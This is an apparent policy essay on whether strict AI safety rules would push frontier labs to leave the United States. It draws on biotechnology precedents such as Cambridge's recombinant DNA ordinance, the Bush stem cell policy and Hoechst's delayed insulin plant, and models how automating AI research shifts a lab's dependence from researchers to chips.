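The Gulf states have the energy and money that Singapore and Britain lack, but they depend on the US government for advanced chips. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. An American lab that moved to Abu Dhabi to escape US rules could still have to negotiate with US officials over its chips.

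Britain and Canada are the most realistic choices for a lab that wants to keep its researchers. The labs already employ several hundred people in London, and Toronto is in the same time zone as New York. A lab could not count on escaping safety rules for long in either country, since both have considered laws on advanced AI and could copy an American one. If a lab moved to either, the United States would lose jobs, tax revenue and some control over the lab, but the move wouldn't by itself give China a better model.

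## What biotechnology researchers did when rules tightened

No frontier lab has had to decide whether to leave because of a strict safety rule, but biotechnology researchers and companies have faced similar choices. They are a closer comparison than polluting factories because small teams of specialists did much of the work and could often take what they needed with them. Between the 1970s and the 2010s, governments restricted biotechnology research over fears of dangerous microbes, objections to destroying human embryos and distrust of genetically modified crops. Some researchers and companies moved, though usually temporarily or with only part of their work.

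### A month at Porton Down

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Many of them worried that it could create dangerous microbes, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, with the lightest physical safeguards, to P4, with the heaviest.

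Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, went further. In July 1976, after Harvard proposed a P3 laboratory, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments (Science for the People, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1976). The council later extended it by three months (The Harvard Crimson, *Testing ‘God’s Law’*). A board of residents then considered whether anyone had proved the research safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt" (Scheffler, *Asilomar Goes Underground*, 2025). That standard is close to an affirmative safety requirement, but the 1977 ordinance was milder. It banned P4 work, required other experiments to follow the NIH guidelines, and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees.

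While Harvard's new laboratory was under construction, its biologists borrowed bench space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, or further away. Walter Gilbert, who went furthest, needed a P4 laboratory to try to make bacteria produce human insulin. In 1978 he flew to England with a group of students and young researchers and what he called "a laboratory in a kit". They spent a month at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, as he recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*.

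The experiment failed because Gilbert's team had brought equipment contaminated with rat DNA, and they isolated the gene for rat insulin instead. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reported that the experiment was possible only in Britain because the regulations there were less strict. But the team still had to change clothes, shower on the way in and out, and keep gas masks nearby. They had travelled to find a high-security laboratory they could use, and they went home afterwards.

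A rival team from the California start-up Genentech and the City of Hope hospital produced human insulin in bacteria that summer without leaving the state. They built the gene chemically instead of copying it from human tissue, because the NIH guidelines treated synthetic DNA more leniently. Adapting their method to the rule proved faster than moving to another country.

### Why companies chose the strict city

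Gilbert also helped found the biotechnology company Biogen in 1978. It put its headquarters in Switzerland and planned laboratories in several countries so that no single government could stop its work. When it looked for an American site in 1980, an investor warned that the Cambridge committee would limit what it could do. Biogen told the city that Cambridge was "only a preference", hinting that it might go elsewhere, as AI labs now hint to legislators.

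Biogen chose Cambridge even though its rules were stricter than those elsewhere, and Scheffler's work with the company's internal documents shows why. Biogen's American scientific advisers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT. The company had found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden were uneasy about the work. In Cambridge, the political fight was over. "There is a degree of predictability in dealing with Cambridge," a Biogen lawyer told The Harvard Crimson (1980).

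Biogen even helped to revive the rules. Its inquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and the company worked with officials on a new version that also covered manufacturing. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to a proposed annual review of its permit because the city could have used it to shut a plant that had cost millions of dollars to build. The council settled for a yearly inspection and passed the ordinance in April 1981.

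The Genetics Institute, another company with Harvard founders, first tried places without such rules. In Somerville, 200 residents came to question its plans, and the city seemed ready to ban the technique. The company then opened in Boston, where hundreds of people attended hearings and the company waited while the city wrote an ordinance. It moved to Cambridge in 1982.

Clear rules also helped companies borrow money. Venture capitalists would pay for scientists but often not for buildings, so young companies needed bank loans for laboratories that could cost four times as much as ordinary offices. Lenders asked the city committee for proof that a company had gone through the local approval process. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had adopted regulations on recombinant DNA, many with the industry's encouragement.

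In GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), Biogen's co-founder Phillip Sharp and the developer David Clem both credit the rules with drawing companies to Cambridge. Biogen's papers from 1980 are better evidence than memories half a century later, but they give at least as much weight to the universities. Biogen's lawyer also pointed out that the rules required little the company wasn't already doing. Cambridge therefore shows that companies may prefer a known rule to an unknown one if they can afford to comply, but not that they would welcome a rule that could stop their main work.

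Biotechnology companies shopped around for lenient towns more in California than near Boston, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025). Genentech settled in South San Francisco partly because its managers feared that Berkeley would regulate it. Cetus, a Berkeley company, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville, and stayed when Emeryville passed its own rules, hoping that nobody would enforce them. A company could escape a town's rules by moving a few miles within the cluster, but an AI lab would have to leave the cluster to escape a rule that covered all of California.

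### Stem cells after August 2001

The next dispute was over federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. At the time, scientists had to destroy an embryo to obtain them. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited the funding to cell lines (populations of cells grown in a laboratory) that already existed. American scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, as long as they kept that work separate from federally funded work.

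The most famous departure was that of Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, points out that Pedersen had decided to leave before Bush announced his policy, though people often cite the policy as the reason. Pedersen blamed political uncertainty that threatened his research. His case suggests that scientists may leave because they can't tell what the rule will be, although a single case can't show how often this happens.

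Levine surveyed American stem cell scientists in 2005 and a comparison group of other biomedical researchers a few months later. Of those who ran laboratories, 34% of the stem cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the others. After he adjusted for age, tenure and the general attractions of each state, stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws scored about one point higher on a ten-point scale of inclination to move.

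Levine's survey measured intentions, and only about a third of the stem cell scientists he contacted responded. Most of those who planned to move had another American institution in mind. When he asked laboratory heads what would matter most in choosing a new job, 37% picked the strength of the network of collaborators and 15% picked state funding for stem cell research.

Judging by the affiliations on published papers, moves abroad by human embryonic stem cell researchers rose briefly in 2003, but the rise was too small to distinguish from normal movement among life scientists. California had more success attracting them. In November 2004, its voters approved about $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. Among these researchers who changed city, the share who moved to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell to around 7%.

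At least for a while, the Bush policy hurt American research much more than it reduced the number of scientists in the country. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured follow-up research by counting later papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, all published before the policy. They compared American citations with foreign ones, then made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that scientists had discovered at about the same time. The policy didn't affect RNA interference research, so the second comparison showed how the American share of stem cell citations would probably have changed without the limits.

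| Period | American follow-up research, relative to the rest of the world and to RNA interference |
|---|---|
| 2001 | About half the expected level |
| 2002–03 | 59% below |
| 2004–07 | 29% below |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear gap |

Researchers at the 25 leading American universities caught up almost completely, while those elsewhere remained behind. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, but few universities could raise so much. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but then held up, so some scientists seem to have got around the limits by sharing the work with a laboratory abroad. Others did less stem cell research. Fred Gage stayed at the Salk Institute in San Diego but said he was "limiting my effort in this field", according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

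State money arrived too late to start the recovery, since no state awarded research grants until December 2005 and lawsuits held up most of California's funding. But state money did affect where the work took place. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found that from about 2007, publications rose steeply in the states that had funded the field early and fell in those that never did. California produced 30% of the American papers.

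Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research over the decade. American scientists took part in 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same share as in RNA interference. This is compatible with the steep early fall that Furman and colleagues found. Scientists worldwide published only 42 papers in the field in the five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so the early years add little to a ten-year total.

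Countries that restricted the research itself did worse. Vakili and colleagues grouped together ten countries, including Germany, France and Japan, where law or custom constrained the work. These countries produced 28% of papers on other stem cells but only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells. They may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that scientists can get around a limit on one source of funding much more easily than a limit on the work. An AI safety rule would normally limit the work, so a lab couldn't escape it by finding a new investor.

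### Hoechst waits for a law

In 1984, the German chemical company Hoechst applied for permission to make human insulin with altered bacteria at its main site in Frankfurt. West Germany had no binding rules for factories that used genetic engineering, which proved worse for the company than strict rules would have been.

Environmental groups objected to Hoechst's $40 million biotech plant in West Germany, and the state administrator's office approved one stage of the project, then reversed its decision (The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*). Officials who lacked the expertise to judge the plant turned to a federal advisory commission, but no law defined the commission's powers over permits, according to a complaint in the records of the Bundestag, the German parliament. In November 1989 a court in Kassel ordered Hoechst to stop building, ruling that companies couldn't construct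 or run such plants until parliament specifically allowed the technology (Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*).

Parliament passed a Genetic Engineering Act in June 1990, partly because of this dispute, which gave Hoechst a way to get approval. A *German Genetic Engineering Act* (1993) revised the procedure, with duties that depended on how risky the work was. Even so, the plant didn't begin regular production until the late 1990s, about fifteen years after the application.

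Hoechst had an unusually good reason to leave. The ban covered making genetically engineered insulin in Germany but not selling it there, so foreign competitors could supply German patients while Hoechst's plant stood idle. The company could have built a factory abroad and exported the insulin to Germany. Some of its other work may have gone abroad. India Environment Portal's *Those were the days* reports that German chemical companies were shifting some operations to friendlier countries, but gives no figures. In 1981, before the insulin dispute began, Hoechst had agreed to spend about $70 million on molecular biology at a Boston hospital to gain expertise it lacked, so not all of its foreign research was a response to German rules.

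The insulin business stayed in Frankfurt and grew. Hoechst's drug company and Pfizer built another insulin plant there in 1998–99, creating 200 jobs, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. In 2017 the regional authority was still dealing with insulin production at the same industrial park, by then under the French company Sanofi (Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt, 2017). Waiting did hurt Hoechst badly, since it lost most of two decades in a market that its competitors had entered in the early 1980s.

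### The crops that Europe wouldn't plant

European rules on genetically modified crops produced the clearest case of a company moving its headquarters. EU law requires a company to submit a risk assessment and get approval before farmers can grow such a crop commercially. From 1998 to 2004, governments that distrusted the technology blocked new approvals, and field trials fell by roughly three-quarters between 1998 and 2001.

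A company could satisfy the safety regulators and still be unable to sell its seed. The EU approved MON 810, an insect-resistant maize from the American company Monsanto, in 1998. Seven years later, Monsanto's German subsidiary had to sue the national seed office to get a decision on the maize (Hofmann, 2005, *Seven years lost for genetic engineering*). Germany banned farmers from planting it in 2009. BASF, a German chemical company, waited about thirteen years for the EU to approve a potato it had designed to make starch for industry. The EU approved it in 2010, but few farmers planted it.

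In January 2012, BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to North Carolina. It stopped developing crops meant only for European farmers, closed two smaller sites, and cut or moved about 140 jobs. It continued plant research in Berlin and in Ghent, Belgium, and BASF itself stayed in Germany.

Customers strongly influenced this decision. Farmers in North and South America were buying modified seed on a huge scale, while most European farmers couldn't or wouldn't buy it. BASF would have had a reason to put its managers near the buyers even if Europe had made research easy. But regulation had helped to close the European market, so the rules and the customers are not separate explanations.

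### What decided each case

The cases differ mainly in whether researchers could continue the work at home, how easily they could move it elsewhere, and whether the company could sell the resulting product where it was already based.

| Case | Could the work go on at home? | Could people take it with them? | Could they sell the result at home? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert's insulin experiment | Not in Cambridge | Yes, by plane | Yes | A month in England |
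| Embryonic stem cells | Yes, without federal money | Mostly | There was no product yet | New funders and foreign co-authors |
| Hoechst's insulin plant | No, until a law allowed it | No | Yes | Waiting |
| European modified crops | Yes, but field trials were hard | Mostly | Hardly | BASF moved a headquarters and some research |
| An AI lab that needs approval to train | Only after approval | Models yes, most chips no | Yes, unless the rule covers sales | Unknown |

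Whether researchers left depended on more than how easily they could move their work. Most stem cell scientists stayed, though they could have taken their skills abroad, because they could find other funding and wanted to keep their colleagues. Gilbert needed only a short trip, because he could pack his equipment and had a single experiment that he couldn't do at home. BASF gave up on the European market for genetically modified crops as well as moving work out of Germany. None of these companies or universities moved all its research and leadership to another country.

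### How far the comparison holds for AI

Someone who fears relocation could find support in these cases. An AI research team resembles Gilbert's group more than Hoechst's factory, and its materials are even easier to move. Gilbert had to carry glass plates across the Atlantic, while a lab could send model files to its London office over the internet. Staff who ran a banned experiment in London also wouldn't have to leave after a month, as Gilbert's group did.

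AI labs can't wait as long as Hoechst did, either. American stem cell research took about six years to recover from a policy that only limited funding. Chinese AI models are months behind American ones, so a two-year delay could put an American lab behind its competitors permanently. That lab would have a stronger reason to move than a scientist in a new field. A strict AI rule might also last much longer. Biologists became less worried about recombinant DNA as they gained experience with it, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years, but concern about AI has grown as the models have improved.

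One argument against relocation is that frontier AI labs need far more equipment than Gilbert did. He needed one secure laboratory for one month, and the British government already had one. A lab that wanted to train a frontier model abroad would need hundreds of thousands of chips and enough power to run them. That makes training hard to move, like Hoechst's plant, even if the finished model is as portable as Gilbert's kit. The US government also didn't object when Gilbert's team left, but it would have much more reason to intervene if a lab tried to take its most valuable model overseas.

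BASF is also a weak precedent for an American lab because it moved towards its customers, whereas a lab that left the United States would usually move away from its largest market. The precedent would fit better if Congress banned the sale of frontier models and other large countries still allowed it. A lab might then shift its business abroad, as BASF did. Or it might copy Genentech and train a different kind of model that the rule didn't cover. That would be cheaper than moving, and it could defeat the purpose of the rule even if no lab left.

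On balance, the biotechnology cases suggest that individual projects are more likely to move than whole labs. They are least useful for predicting what would happen if a government banned all frontier training for years, because none of these rules stopped a company's entire business. BASF and Hoechst could rely on revenue from their other products in the meantime, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business.

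How a government writes an approval rule could matter as much as how strict the rule is. Biologists knew how to build a P4 laboratory, so they could tell what the NIH guidelines required. AI researchers don't yet know how to prove that a frontier model is safe. If a law demanded such proof without saying what would count, labs would be in the position Hoechst was in before 1990, when officials could neither approve its plant nor explain what would change their minds. A published test with a deadline for the regulator's answer would be closer to what Biogen found in Cambridge.

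California's proposed cap on self-improving AI would set measurable limits, but officials would adjust them every three months. Biogen put up with inspections and fees in Cambridge but objected to a permit that the city could reconsider once a year. An AI lab that has committed to data centres for a decade would have similar reasons to object, and might put its next project somewhere with steadier rules.

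## Whether automated AI research would loosen the ties

In the biotechnology cases, a company that wanted to move its research had to take its scientists along or find new ones. Frontier labs hope to hand much of their research to AI. A lab that managed this could leave most of its staff behind, but it would depend even more on computing power.

### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The estimate is based on ratings by the company's own models, and counts work as led by Claude if Claude completed it with people supervising only at a high level. Models may overrate each other's work, but if they did so equally in both months, Claude's share still rose steeply.

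AI also writes most of Anthropic's code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's October securities filing put the share above 90% for September. Code is easy to count, but it is a weaker measure of research progress. If a researcher spent half her time coding and the other half on work that every result also required, instant coding would only double her output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit METR, similarly argues that eight times as much code needn't mean eight times as much research.

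OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the AI agents its researchers use ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays in mid-August for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. An agent may achieve much less than a person in eight hours, so the ratio doesn't show how much labour the agents replaced. OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had stepped in at least once.

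OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

METR came closest to measuring how much all this speeds up progress. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration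 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

### What researchers and computing power each contribute

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with two inputs. K is the computing power a lab uses for experiments. L is research labour, which both people and AI systems can supply. If the two inputs have equal weight, the formula is

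Output = (½K^q + ½L^q)^(1/q), where q = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can substitute between researchers and computing. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, a lab that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing per researcher. When σ is above 1, a lab that is short of chips can make up for much of the shortage with more thought, such as better experiment design. When σ is below 1, extra researchers soon lack the computing to run their experiments.

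Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite answers. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs used far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, they were replacing people with chips, and σ was 2.58. But frontier models were also growing, so it became more expensive to test an idea at close to full scale. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, σ was –0.10. Their model rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

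Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio were constant, but it could badly distort the result if the true ratio changed over the years.

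The labs and their critics also disagree about how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had suggested that they would need to work roughly 40 times as fast, about ten times the speed-up it was seeing. If each doubling of researchers' speed raises progress by the same percentage, that percentage is about 35% on Redwood's guess and 14% on Anthropic's.

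Automation would change what a lab would lose by moving. A hypothetical lab might start with 1,000 researchers, then add AI systems that do the work of another 9,000. Those systems run on the lab's own chips, so if the lab lost half its chips, it would lose half its AI workers as well as half its experiments.

| | Easy substitution (σ = 2.58) | Hard substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output after automation, relative to before | 4.6 times | 1.8 times |
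| Loss if half the staff refuse to move, before automation | 27% | 33% |
| Loss if half the staff refuse to move, after automation | 4% | 0.5% |
| Loss if the lab loses half its chips, before automation | 27% | 33% |
| Loss if the lab loses half its chips, after automation | 46% | 50% |

In both columns, automation makes staff matter much less and chips much more. The benefits of agglomeration come through people, so the Bay Area's pull would weaken as people's share of the output fell. In the worked example of when moving is worthwhile, the hypothetical lab lost $2.5 billion a year from working in a worse place. If that loss came entirely from being far from other researchers, automation would cut it to about $400 million under easy substitution. Moving to escape the reporting rule would still lose money, since it would save the lab only $100 million a year. But moving to escape the approval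 rule, which only broke even before, would leave the lab $10.5 billion ahead over five years, before the cost of moving and any retaliation.

The elasticity matters most for a small team that sets up abroad with few chips. Suppose the team has 100 researchers and a tenth of the lab's chips. Under hard substitution, it could never produce more than 11% of what the lab produces, however cheap its AI workers became to run, because it would have too few chips to test more of their ideas. Under easy substitution, it could match the lab's output once its AI workers were about 15 times cheaper to run.

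That might not take long. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls three- to tenfold each year. If running costs fell as quickly, AI workers would be 15 times cheaper in one to two and a half years. But the lab at home would probably find similar savings meanwhile, so the team would only have reached the point where the lab used to be.

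The example also assumes that AI can replace any researcher. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. That share shrinks as AI improves. Until it is close to zero, a departing lab would have fewer people to persuade, but each refusal would hurt it more. If 50 people decide what the lab trains next and 25 of them won't leave San Francisco, the move could fail even though AI does nearly everything else.

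### Copying a model and building a data centre

A finished model is easy to move. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, lists a version of the Chinese model Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At one byte each, these would take up 2.4 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can send abroad in 32 minutes.

One cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips has enough memory to hold the two-terabyte model several times over, so a team abroad could run a few copies the same day. Running many more would take a data centre. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match top researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. A lab can't send that computing power over a network, and a new site abroad typically takes two to three years to get its first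 chips running.

In the past, the files alone would have been much less useful. A lab also needed people who knew, for example, why the last training run had failed, and they might have stayed in San Francisco. At OpenAI, AI agents now seem to provide some of this know-how. Employees say the agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help.

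A team that took the agents, the code and the records of earlier runs would therefore take part of the help desk with it. Agents can also log everything they try, whereas a researcher may never write up a failed experiment. OpenAI's evidence is partly anecdotal, and it is more about repairs than about judging which results to trust. But the know-how in a lab's model can reach people who have no contact with its staff. Labs sell access to their models, so a start-up in Lisbon can rent some of that know-how, which would shrink the cluster's advantage even if no lab moved.

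### Why a lab might find it easier to leave

With enough automation, a lab could relocate with a small team, a copy of its model and some computing power abroad. A host country could find visas for 200 people far more easily than for 2,000. The lab could also keep its plan secret more easily. A secret departure seemed impossible to Woodruff because hundreds or thousands of people would have to know, but a lab in which 50 people direct the research might not have to tell that many.

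The team might not need many chips at first. If a frontier lab's computing power could run millions of AI researchers, 1% of it could run at least 10,000, which is probably more researchers than the lab employs today. One percent of the computing power OpenAI had in May 2026 is about 17,000 H100 equivalents. Data centres of that size are common enough that the team could plausibly rent one in an allied country.

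That would leave little computing power for experiments, so the plan depends on research labor being an easy substitute for it. The plan also depends on AI systems doing a top researcher's work, which they can't yet do without help. The lab's rivals at home would have a hundred times as many AI researchers as the team abroad, so the team could fall behind even if its work were excellent.

### Why a lab might find it harder

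If AI research were automated, chips would be the lab's workforce as well as its equipment. In the invented example, a lab that loses half its chips after automation loses about half its output. If the lab relocated without the US government's consent, the government could cause such a loss by ordering the lab's cloud suppliers to cut it off.

Faster progress also means an interruption sets a lab back further. At twice the earlier pace, a lab that waits two years for a foreign data centre falls behind by what used to be four years of progress. Chan and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, in which progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all AI research and no other bottleneck appeared. A lab that lost a month at that pace would fall behind by what is now ten months of progress.

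Cunningham and colleagues find that AI isn't yet improving fast enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. By their rough calculation, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI ability would have to make research at least 15% more productive, and the recent figure is about 9%. That figure has risen lately, so they don't rule out AI reaching the threshold soon.

Faster research would also make a strict rule more burdensome. If research moved twice as fast, a regulator that made a lab wait six months before training would set it back by what used to be a year's progress, giving it a stronger reason to leave. But unless the lab already had enough chips abroad, leaving in a hurry would interrupt its work for much longer than the wait would.

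OpenAI's records suggest that a lab has easier ways to respond to a safety rule than relocating. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power it used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models. This is weak evidence about how a lab would respond to a law that lasted for years, because OpenAI imposed the restriction itself and the figures cover only one week. But it does show that a lab can quickly find another use for its chips when it can't use them as planned.

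Governments would also have more reason to watch the labs. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, want policymakers to consider closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, and ways to pause particular work there. They also suggest running some AI research systems on networks with no outside connection, partly to prevent theft of the model. Such isolation would also prevent a lab from quickly sending a copy abroad over the internet.

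With its June order against Anthropic, the US government showed that it can restrict access to a model within hours. It may see more reason to do so as AI takes over more of the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

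For the next few years, automation seems more likely to strengthen a lab's ties to the United States than to weaken them, because AI agents still need skilled people to direct them and most of the chips they run on are in America. Ties to California could weaken, though, because most frontier data centres are already in other states. A lab that needed fewer researchers could move its remaining staff to Austin and keep using the same chips. Automation could therefore make a strict Californian rule on development easier to escape, but a federal one harder.

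### Trends to watch

| Trend | If labs are becoming freer to leave the US | If they are becoming more tied to it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff per unit of research output | Falls sharply | May also fall, but the need for chips grows | No agreed measure; total staff at frontier labs doubled or tripled each year in 2023–25 |
| Share of frontier compute outside the US | Rises | Stays level or falls | About 28% of all AI compute since 2022, but 22% of new compute in early 2026 |
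| New labs far from existing clusters | Small teams reach the frontier | They stay well behind or depend on the large labs' models | Few clear cases |

A fall in headcount alone wouldn't settle the question, because both forecasts allow for it. If headcount fell while the American share of compute held steady, labs would have become less tied to San Francisco but no less tied to the United States. If the foreign share of compute also rose, a move abroad would become much more realistic. The most direct evidence would be a new lab, far from any cluster, that had trained its own frontier model. A start-up in Lisbon that builds on Claude wouldn't show that anyone could train a frontier model there.

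Prices could also help show whether the ties are loosening. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that rising compute prices would be a sign of algorithms improving faster than the supply of chips can grow. A lab abroad that was already short of compute would then have to pay more for it. If the pay of top researchers in the Bay Area fell relative to the price of compute, the cluster there would probably be becoming less attractive to labs. Rising pay would be consistent with a few people having become the bottleneck.

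Outsiders can see data centres in satellite images, but they can't see how much of a lab's research is done by AI. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring labs to report, in a standard form, how much of their research AI does and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would also help economists estimate σ better.
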